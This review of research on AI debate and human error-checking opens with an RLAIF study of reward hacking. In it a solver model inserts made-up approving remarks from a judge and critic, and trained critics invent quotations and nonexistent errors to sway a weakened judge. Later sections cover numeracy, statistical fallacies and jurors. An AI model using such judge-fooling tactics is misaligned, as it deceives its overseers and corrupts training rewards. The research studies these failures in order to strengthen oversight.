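The debaters in those experiments had not been trained against their judge. Such training gives a model the chance to discover which mistakes the judge makes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent the model from exploiting those mistakes. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward, so reward hacking is the same as judge hacking.

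They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of them itself. The model in training was a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started slightly below the judge and soon overtook it. Each round of training worked like this:

1. The model, acting as solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution for the judge.
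2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge never changes.

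The comparison without a critic left out the second step. A third version based its rewards on the known answers to show what an almost perfect judge could achieve. In the other versions, the researchers used the known answers only to measure results.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
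| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The difference in peak accuracy is only two percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so cannot stop training at that point.

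To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP counts right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. MCC declined steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. MCC does not separate discrimination from suspicion as cleanly as d′ does. Judges A and B in the earlier example have almost the same d′, but A's MCC is 0.30 and B's is 0.25. The decline could therefore mean that the judge became too trusting or that it could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

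### What the solver learned without a critic

Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or an approving critic in comments within its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, took shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over training and became more superficial.

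One of its wrong solutions concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. At lunchtime a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the problem is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. It assumed that letter 9 would always come next.

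But letter 9 may already have been typed before lunch, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there is one possible typing order if letter 9 is already done and k + 1 if it is yet to arrive. Adding k + 2 over all 128 piles gives 704. The solver made no arithmetic errors, and the judge praised the correct calculation of 2⁷ but accepted the false assumption behind it. The solution also included made-up remarks from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who praised the logic, although no critic had taken part.

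These tricks also worked on new problems. Rewards from the judge rose almost as much on new problems as on training problems, whereas the gap was much larger when rewards were based on known answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. This fits Buhl and colleagues' concern that systematic errors do more damage in training than random ones.

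A critic could expose some mistakes in a few words. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers whose product is 1. It showed that their sum must be at least about 3.62, then assumed the sum could equal that minimum. The critic objected that no such numbers exist. The sum could reach that value only if all three numbers were equal, but then each would be 1 and their sum would be 3. The judge worked through the objection and correctly rejected the solution.

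### Restraining the critic

Debate did not work well until the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary experiments with no word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that exceeded them. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and used more bold type. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained without a restraint like this will probably learn to exploit the judge.

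A drawback of word limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic needs only a sentence or two to show why letter 9 can arrive later, but an objection to a long statistical model might need several pages.

Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only mistakes that changed the answer, and another told it to present the strongest case against the solver. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either version, because its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the answer. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom persuaded the judge in a majority of its eight verdicts.

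In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for telling the truth. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge, which may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Similarly, in the failed logic debates from 2024, the losing side had often found the flaw.

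Some other methods that seemed sensible failed. The researchers asked the solver to divide its solution into short numbered steps, hoping these would be easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The result suggests that dividing a solution into clear steps is not enough by itself to help a judge find errors. It does not contradict the theory of debate, in which an opponent leads the judge to the false step, because this experiment had no opponent. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions also led to faster hacking, and using a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than having none.

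### Critics that invent errors

The main judge could often check an answer by solving the problem again. To see what happened when it couldn't, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge sooner. A critic made the weakened judge more reliable, but still much less reliable than the original judge with a critic.

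The critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solver's work, accused the solver of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Its valid objections were mostly about numbers or symbols the solver had copied wrongly.

Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to check a derivative carefully without saying what was wrong with it. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted the answer. With replies, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the original judge with a single critique. Replies had made no difference with the original judge or in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Replies may matter mainly when the judge cannot tell a bluff from a real objection without help.

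The researchers also told some models to mislead the judge by planting one subtle error in the solution, such as a wrong sign or an off-by-one count, that would change the final answer. This comes close to the planted-error experiment that nobody has yet run on people. But early in training the solver was bad at deception. It made obvious leaps in its reasoning, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, because that won more often. The code debates at New York University had the same problem.

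In one of these early attempts, the judge made an arithmetic error. The problem asked for the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root, all rounded down, differ from one another and from the number itself. The solver answered 1,024. The judge first calculated the eighth root of 1,024 as about 1.78 instead of about 2.38. It then noticed a contradiction, since a number whose eighth root is below 2 must be smaller than 256. It also wrongly gave 1,024 as the known answer to the problem. It then recalculated, which a 50-word limit would have left no room to do, found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and correctly rejected the answer.

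When told to mislead, the critic reported nonexistent arithmetic errors in correct solutions, and the weakened judge accepted these reports. Training did not stop this. The result is worrying for debates about numbers because anyone with a calculator could easily have disproved the reports, but the judge did not recalculate.

Surprisingly, the solver's accuracy still rose to about the same peak as with an ordinary critic. One possible reason is that training depends on which solutions get more reward, and invented errors may lower the reward for right and wrong solutions alike. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's invented errors reduce those figures to 50% and 20%. Right answers still get more reward, but the judge now rejects half of them. A judge can be good enough to train a model in mathematics but too unreliable to settle a single dispute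 about a particular number.

### A second training experiment

At about the same time, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, and compared the results with those of training without a critic and training on known answers. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this worsened during training.

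Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the models and problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve and their judge could already mark well. To leave room for improvement, they limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both the solver and the critic still had something to learn. When a critic has little left to learn about finding real errors, it may gain more by inventing false ones. This explanation is plausible, but neither team varied these factors one at a time.

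The two results also conflict less than they first appear to. Kenton and colleagues saw their critic exploit the judge when they set no word limit, and again when they weakened the judge. With the weakened judge and a critic told to mislead, they too found that accuracy rose while verdicts were poor. Their main result differs because the judge also stayed reliable, which required a fairly capable judge and a restrained critic.

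### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kenton and colleagues told the judge to rule only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct, as the mistaken 0.9% would in the medical example. The rule also makes judging harder, because even if the critic exposes a flaw, the final answer could still be right. The judge may have to solve the problem from the beginning to find out, which removes much of the advantage of checking a single step.

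MCC has the same limitation, since it counts a rejection as correct whatever the judge's reason. This matters because models in Recchia and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws* that were about equally good at rejecting flawed solutions differed in how well they located the flaws. The weakened judge might reject a wrong answer because it accepted an error the critic had invented, and its MCC would improve. In training, that verdict would lower the reward for the wrong answer but also reward the critic for inventing the error.

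To measure error detection directly, an experimenter would have to record which line the judge objected to and compare it with the line that is wrong. Elasky and colleagues' review of transcripts goes part of the way, since it records whether a judge did any checking of its own. Even that may not be enough, because the critic in the sweets problem did some checking, but only of the arithmetic.

### From model judges to people

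Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges correct their answers but did little for most of the weaker AI models they tested. A failure with model judges is therefore weak evidence that debate would fail with people. Likewise, the success in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment does not show that people would do as well.

The judge in that experiment was quite unlike a layperson. It could solve two-thirds of the competition problems without help and write thousands of words of working before each of its eight verdicts. Most people could not solve these problems and would have to depend on what the debaters told them. In that respect they may resemble the weakened judge, which believed invented errors. But a person with a calculator and twenty minutes could check an alleged multiplication error, while the weakened judge had no calculator and no room to work through the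 calculation.

People and models probably also fall for different things. Few people would accept a solution because of made-up praise from the judge, which appeared in almost every solution late in training. Many doctors confuse a test's detection rate with the chance of illness after a positive result, but a capable model may know the correct formula. A debater trained against one kind of judge would learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses, and its tricks might not work on the other kind. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so their errors may overlap in ways that a person's and a model's would not.

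These experiments use model judges as a stand-in for people, but Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could well use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, the experiments test something close to the real process. People would then have to decide whether the judging model is reliable, and might seldom see the individual debates.

The training experiments are most useful to research on human judges as a source of difficult test material. Training produced critics that write too much, quote words the solver never wrote, and report arithmetic errors that do not exist. Experimenters could show judges critiques from late in training, some naming a real error and some an invented one, and record whether the judges recalculate the disputed line before deciding.

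## How well people notice wrong numbers

To recalculate a disputed number, a judge has to know how to do the calculation. If nobody has disputed the number, the judge must first suspect that it is wrong. Psychologists have studied both abilities, mostly in people using calculators, reading research summaries or marking proofs rather than judging debates.

### What adults can do with numbers

Numeracy tests consist of short questions about everyday quantities. In one question on an eight-question scale that Isaac Lipkus and colleagues published in 2001, test-takers work out how many of 1,000 people would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10% (the answer is 100). In a harder one, they work out how many of 10,000 people would catch an infection if the chance is 0.0005 (the answer is 5). Anyone who finds these difficult will struggle with the first line of the medical example, which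 requires calculating 1% of 10,000.

In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, tested the numeracy of people aged 16 to 65 and sorted them into six levels. The averages below come from its *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

| Level | Share of adults | What people at this level can do |
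|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve single-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 16.3% | Solve problems of one or two steps when the mathematics is explicit |
| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out calculations with several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Decide how to use the information given and combine sources of data |
| 4 | 12.2% | Devise a strategy for problems in unfamiliar settings |
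| 5 | 1.7% | Judge whether a data set supports or refutes a claim |

Most adults at Level 2 could probably work out 9% of 9,900 and so catch the arithmetic slip in the medical example. Seeing that a test's detection rate isn't the answer to the question is closer to Level 5, which only about one adult in 60 reached. This comparison is rough because the survey asked people to solve problems, not to find mistakes in someone else's solution.

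If a developer picked three judges at random from this population, the chance that at least one would be at Level 4 or 5 is about 36%. The chance would be 67% in Finland, where 31% of adults reach those levels, and 6% in Chile, where 2% do. Judges must also be able to follow a written debate. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts almost one adult in three at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy. People who sign up to judge long debates are probably better at both than the average adult, and an experimenter could check this by giving them a short test first.

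### A calculator that gave wrong answers

Being good with numbers helps a judge little if they never think to check them. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) measured how often people become suspicious of a wrong result without being warned about it.

Researchers told 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that they were trying out a tutoring program. The students solved six problems with an on-screen calculator and no time limit. For half of them, the calculator gave answers that were 15% too high on the third and fifth problems. It displayed 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 minus 1,942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 divided by 12. Students who entered the calculation again got the same wrong answer.

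LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they entered the calculation at least twice, or if they saw the wrong result and gave the right answer anyway. Of those who used the calculator, 20 out of 94 showed suspicion about the subtraction and 8 out of 109 about the division. Students with a working calculator got these problems right 97.5% and 87% of the time, respectively, so the problems were not hard. When the program asked for feedback at the end, four of the 120 students with the faulty calculator said they had doubted it.

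The researchers also varied how the problems were presented. Some students saw only numbers, while others saw a short story about a grandmother's age or a tuition bill. Some had to wait four seconds for each result, which might have given them time to estimate it themselves. Neither change made a significant difference in this first study, but students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to become suspicious.

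The researchers then looked for an error that people would notice. In small pilot studies, they tried answers that were 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% too high, and only the largest error raised suspicion substantially. With an error that size, the answer for the age in 1994 of a woman born in 1942 was 114, and the answer for the price of each credit hour, when a student paid $6,766 for 12, was about $1,240. A second study used these errors with 120 students at Texas Tech University and added two that broke a basic rule of arithmetic, such as a negative result from multiplying two negative numbers. A third study repeated the second with 122 students and offered high scorers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

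| Problem | Right answer | Suspicious when the answer was 15% too high | Suspicious of a larger error | Same errors, with a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 21% (shown 60) | 61% (shown 114) | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 7% (shown 648) | 15% (shown about 1,240) | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | | 58% (shown −63) | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | | 26% (shown 3.45) | 38% |

Even when the calculator more than doubled the answer, 39% of its users accepted the subtraction result and 85% accepted the division result. The difficulty of doing the problem in one's head mattered more than the type of error. Errors that broke a rule were not reliably easier to notice than those that were merely too large.

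Concrete wording helped a great deal once the errors were large. In the second study, it made the odds that a student would become suspicious about eight times as high. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that larger errors raised suspicion only among students who saw the problems as stories. An answer of 114 looks odd as a person's age, because few people live that long, but not as the result of a subtraction. An opponent in a debate could use this by restating a suspect figure in terms familiar to the judge, such as a price per person.

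Students offered the prize did better on the numeracy questions than students in the earlier studies, so the prize seems to have made them try harder. But they were no more suspicious of the calculator. This is only modest evidence that payment doesn't help, since the prize was small and the paid and unpaid students took part in separate studies. The finding also fits the results of Recchia and colleagues, whose paid participants were no more accurate than the model they were checking.

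These students may have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones than their behaviour suggests. Of those with a working calculator, two in 120 (1.67%) entered the subtraction again. If we treat that as the false alarm rate and 21% as the hit rate, discrimination (d′) is about 1.3 and the criterion (c) is about 1.5. Judge A in the earlier example had a d′ of only 0.78 but flagged 60% of the flawed arguments, because A was far more willing to flag. The estimate for the students is rough, because the false alarm rate rests on two students and the assumption of normal curves matters most at such extreme values. Still, it suggests that they missed errors largely because they hardly ever questioned the calculator, which is sensible with almost any real calculator.

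A debate judge has much more reason for doubt, because one of the two sides is usually wrong. An opponent would also point out that the answer is 52, and the judge could check this with one subtraction. The study is therefore most informative about numbers that neither debater disputes, and about consultancy, where there is no opponent. The study's errors were all equivalent to arithmetic slips.

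The 120 students in the second study were also asked to simplify −5.25² with a calculator that worked correctly, and only seven gave a negative answer of the right size. The answer is −27.5625, because by convention the minus sign applies after the squaring. This is partly a test of notation, but it also shows that a calculator is of limited help when the difficulty is knowing what to calculate. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review of research on nurses' training, reports limited or no benefit from calculators in three comparisons. In the first, calculators were associated with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. In the second, they made no significant difference. In the third, they gave at most a slight overall improvement and didn't help with conceptual problems.

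Numbers can also lead people to calculate without asking whether a calculation is needed. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports three experiments with 3,193 people in which this happened on problems that required no arithmetic. For instance, someone might read that a customer bought a $3 sandwich in a shop that also sells $2 drinks, and answer that the customer spent $5. When a problem had more numerical demands, people did more unnecessary arithmetic and gave fewer correct answers. A debater might therefore be able to hide a formula error by surrounding it with sums that the judge can check.

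### Equations that mean nothing

Some readers think better of an argument because it contains mathematics, even if they can't follow it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees. Each person read the summaries of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about job seekers with criminal records, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. To one of the summaries, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

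T_PP = T_0 − f T_0 d_f² − f T_P d_f

The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither summary mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. On average, people rated a summary 4.7 points higher when it included the equation. The size of the effect depended on their field of study. The intervals in this table are calculated from the spread of ratings that Eriksson reports.

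| Area of degree | People | Extra points for the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. The study did not measure mathematical skill, so scientists may have resisted the equation for some other reason. The medicine group had only 16 people, so the effect there could be large or absent.

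Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment directly, and several attempts to reproduce closely related findings have failed. In *Does reductive information increase satisfaction*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to test whether people prefer explanations that contain irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. They used materials similar or identical to the original ones and found no such preference. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a classroom exercise in which students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without superfluous neuroscience, contrary to earlier findings.

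A 2014 study reported that people believed more strongly in a drug when its description included a trivial bar chart. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the test four times with a total of 623 people and found that the chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. If anything, the chart slightly helped people understand how well the drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen did not retest the original study's finding that a chemical formula made the drug more believable, which is its closest parallel to a nonsense equation.

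An equation may impress a judge without scientific training, but the evidence is one small study with a small average effect. The study also measured how highly participants regarded a piece of research, and they didn't have to decide whether a claim was true. In the detective-story debates, the effect of jargon on verdicts could have been due to chance.

### Numbers that offend a reader's politics

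Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues argued that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their political side, so the most numerate people disagree most about politically charged data. If so, selecting judges for numeracy could make debates about gun laws or immigration worse.

Their experiment used a small table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives one version, in which crime went up or down in cities that did or did not control guns:

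| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share of cities where crime increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which participants did not see, shows that the cities with gun control did better. Many people mistakenly compare 223 with 107 and conclude the opposite.

Kahan and colleagues showed some people a table of results about gun control and showed others the same numbers as results for a skin cream. More numerate people were more likely than others to read the skin-cream table correctly, but with the gun-control table this was true only when the right answer suited their politics.

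In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test on 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original. Supporters of the theory had blamed earlier failures on small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel designed to represent the whole country and confirmed with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. Each participant stated a position on one of five topics, took a nine-question numeracy test, and read a table about that topic that used the numbers from the original study.

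People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped almost exactly as much when it didn't as when it did. On gun control, the pattern leaned the opposite way from the theory. The less numerate half of participants were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, while the more numerate half showed no significant difference.

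People still disagree about the other replications, partly because they disagree about what the effect is. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the six failures is *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which tested 746 people in Western Europe on immigration. Connor and colleagues say they did reproduce the effect but found no greater polarisation among highly numerate people. A guest post on Kahan's blog (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) contested another of the six, by Ballarini and Sloman, arguing that one must first settle what the effect is and whether their study, mainly a test of a way to reduce bias, was a convincing replication of it.

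The large American sample is the best evidence available, and it suggests that developers should prefer numerate judges even for political questions. Such judges will still be biased, and a gap of nine points means that they will sometimes reject a correct figure that offends them and accept a misreading that pleases them. A debater who knows the judge's politics could choose to make errors that favor the judge's views.

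### Whether experts do better

In studies of proofs, research papers and spreadsheets, even people who check mathematics or data as part of their education or work miss many errors.

In 2003 Annie and John Selden reported on eight mathematics undergraduates who read four short arguments and decided whether each proved a theorem. The students' first judgments were right 46% of the time, about as often as guesses would be. By the end of an interview in which they reread the arguments and answered questions about them, they were right 81% of the time. With so few students the exact figures mean little, but the improvement suggests that they could find flaws they had missed at first.

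In a 2005 study, Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave 13 undergraduates a supposed proof that the square root of n grows without limit as n increases. The last step goes from the fact that each square root is larger than the one before to the conclusion that the sequence grows without limit. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the numbers 1 − 1/n also get larger at every step and never pass 1. Only two of the 13 students rejected the proof for this reason. More saw the problem once the interviewer directed them to the last step.

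This closely resembles the formula error in the medical example, and a debate opponent can provide the help the students needed. But the opponent would also have to convince a judge who looks at the disputed step and sees nothing wrong.

In a 2013 study, Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 professional mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. About a quarter said it was, and the rest said it was not. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most did not change their verdict. Some may have understood the objection but thought the gap too small to matter, since mathematicians differ in how much detail they expect. A debate judge would also have to decide whether a gap matters when a debater skips steps.

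Reviewers of medical research do not seem to do better. In a trial that Sara Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008, reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* read three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. They found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Training had little effect, and the averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Most of the errors were in study design or reporting, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, so the trial is indirect evidence about how well people catch wrong calculations. But the reviewers were experienced, and their task was to find faults.

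A reviewer can also reject a paper without finding most of what is wrong with it. Reviewers found the flawed assignment of patients more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Many reviewers therefore recommended rejection because of something else, or because of a general impression.

Checking a spreadsheet is closer to checking a quantitative debate, because the errors are in formulas and figures. In an experiment Raymond Panko published in 1999, 60 students inspected a spreadsheet in which he had planted errors. They found 63% of the errors working alone, and 83% when they then worked in groups of three.

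If three people each missed 37% of the errors independently, together they would find 95%. The groups fell well short of that, probably because their members tended to miss the same errors, as judges on a panel do. But when a panel votes, two judges who miss an error can outvote the one who sees it, whereas in an inspection that person can show it to the others.

These studies suggest that expertise helps, but that experts still miss errors. None directly compared experts and laypeople on the same quantitative errors, and each used a different kind of error, so the percentages can't be ranked against each other. The 63% for spreadsheets also comes from people who knew they were looking for mistakes and could see the formulas, while the students with the faulty calculator had neither advantage.

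### Errors that seldom occur

Experiments usually plant many errors, because researchers need enough of them to count. A judge supervising a good AI system would see errors far less often. For example, the tutors who reviewed messages from LearnLM flagged about one in 700 as factually wrong.

Research on visual search gives a reason to worry that people miss more wrong numbers when such errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, even though the tools were no harder to see when they were rare.

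When a target is rare, people give up sooner, because a quick "no" is nearly always right. They also want stronger evidence before they say "yes". In further experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly raised this threshold, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. A higher threshold is partly reasonable, because the best threshold depends on how common targets are, but at an airport a missed weapon does far more harm than a false alarm.

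Several ways of persuading people to change their criterion failed in those experiments. People did change it when the search was interrupted by short periods in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. They kept the better criterion for a while after targets became rare again. Airports use a related method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards which ones were artificial.

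A developer could do the same with debates by mixing in arguments that contain known errors. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 arguments, 10 of them flawed, and misses three of the flawed ones, the same 30% rate at which people missed the rarest tools. Adding 100 arguments with planted errors would raise the share of flawed arguments to 10%. If the judge then missed 16% of the flaws, one or two of the 10 real errors would get through instead of three. The judge would have to read a tenth more arguments and would raise more false alarms on the 990 sound ones.

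Those miss rates come from pictures, and nobody knows whether they hold for arguments. A screener who looks directly at a gun will usually recognise it, but a judge can look directly at a detection rate of 90% without realising that the question calls for a different figure. Greater alertness should help most with arithmetic slips, which judges are able to check but may not bother to. It should help least with formula errors, where a more suspicious judge may reject more arguments without knowing which are wrong.

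The faulty calculator studies provide limited evidence on whether noticing one wrong number keeps people alert for the next. In the second of the three studies, students who had become suspicious of the results that were too large were not significantly more likely to question the rule-breaking results that followed, but in the third study they were. Becoming suspicious did not lead students to use the calculator less. However, nobody told them that they had caught a real error, and such feedback was part of what worked in visual search.

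Debate changes how rare errors seem to the judge. One of the two sides is normally wrong, so flawed conclusions are common even if each argument has only one false line among 50. When an opponent points out that line, the judge doesn't have to search for it. It then matters how often such objections are right. If the critic objects to nearly everything, as critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to do, sound objections become rare, and a judge who has checked and dismissed 20 false ones may stop checking. Planted cases would therefore need to include sound objections as well as false ones.

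Someone must also decide which kinds of error to plant. Airport software can use a library of known weapons, but a debater in training will shift towards making errors the judge has not practised catching.

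## Jurors faced with opposing statistical arguments

Jurors, much like debate judges, hear two advocates argue for opposite conclusions and have to decide who is right, sometimes when the arguments use figures they could not have worked out alone. Psychologists study this with mock jurors, who read or listen to an invented case and give a verdict. These experiments are the closest human precedent for AI debates about numbers, and in some, researchers deliberately gave people faulty statistical arguments.

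### Two opposite mistakes about one blood test

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, described a murder in which the killer left blood of a type that one person in 100 has. A detective thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour with a bandage is guilty, and then learns that the neighbour has this blood type. How likely is the neighbour to be guilty now?

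If 1,000 investigations reach this point, the suspect is guilty in 100 of them, and the blood always matches. In the other 900 the suspect is innocent, and the blood matches by chance in 1% of cases, which is nine. So 109 suspects match and 100 of those are guilty, which means a suspect who matches has a 92% chance of being guilty.

The prosecutor's fallacy gives a 99% chance of guilt because it treats the 1% chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that a matching person is innocent. This is a formula error, closely related to reporting a medical test's detection rate as the chance of illness. Here the result is close to the right answer only because the detective already had grounds for suspicion. If only blood type linked the neighbour to the crime, he would be one of about 2,000 matching people in a city of 200,000, and his chance of guilt would be about 0.05%.

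The defence attorney's fallacy is to argue that the match means almost nothing because of those 2,000 people, so the estimate should stay at 10%. But hardly any of the 2,000 were ever suspects. In this case, the resulting estimate is much further from the truth than the one produced by the prosecutor's fallacy.

Legal professionals make both mistakes. Thompson and Schumann heard an experienced prosecutor commit the prosecutor's fallacy and found the defence attorney's fallacy in the opinions of several appeal judges. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) reports that defence attorneys have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence, so the names can mislead.

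### Two wrong arguments do not cancel out

Thompson and Schumann gave 73 students a short argument for each fallacy. After each argument, the students said whether its logic was correct and what the detective's new estimate should be.

| | Accepted the defence argument | Rejected the defence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the prosecution argument | 14 | 7 |
| Rejected the prosecution argument | 36 | 16 |

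Fifty students (68%) accepted the defence argument and 21 (29%) accepted the prosecution argument. Fourteen accepted both, even though the match is nearly conclusive under one and nearly worthless under the other. Only 16 rejected both. Some of those 16 may have distrusted arguments about statistics in general. The researchers could not check this because they did not include a sound argument to see whether students would reject it too.

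The students' average estimates were still far below the correct 92% after they had read both arguments. Those who read the prosecution argument first gave an average estimate of 42%, which fell to 29% after they read the defence argument. Those who read the defence argument first went from 18% to 20%. Even among students who had read only the prosecution argument, 18 out of 37 kept their estimate at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have sensed something wrong with the argument and disregarded the blood evidence along with it.

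They also suggest that a lawyer worried about the prosecutor's fallacy might do well to "fight fallacy with fallacy". An AI debater facing a false claim of 99% could likewise win with an equally false claim that the match is worthless, and training would then reward it for the bad argument.

However, neither argument in this experiment gave the right answer or explained what was wrong with the other. In an AI debate, one side would normally defend the correct answer and could explain the other side's mistake. The experiment shows that opposing errors do not cancel out, but it did not test how well people respond to a good correction.

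### Match statistics after a cross-examination

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, ran a larger test with 541 American adults recruited online. Participants read about a man accused of sexual assault who had a plausible alibi. An expert then testified that his DNA or his shoe was consistent with traces from the scene, and described the strength of this evidence in one of three ways:

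- the chance that a random person or shoe would match, either one in 100 or one in a million
- how many times more likely the result was if the trace came from the suspect, either 100 or a million
- words, either "moderate support" or "very strong support"

After reading a cross-examination of the expert and a summary of each side's points, participants gave a verdict and judged several statements about what the expert had said. Almost two-thirds (63.6%) accepted at least one statement that confused the chance of a random match with the chance that someone else left the trace, which is nearly the same mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy. About half (49.1%) accepted the defence attorney's fallacy. Yet participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7 on average, so asking judges whether they followed a statistical argument may not reveal much about whether they did.

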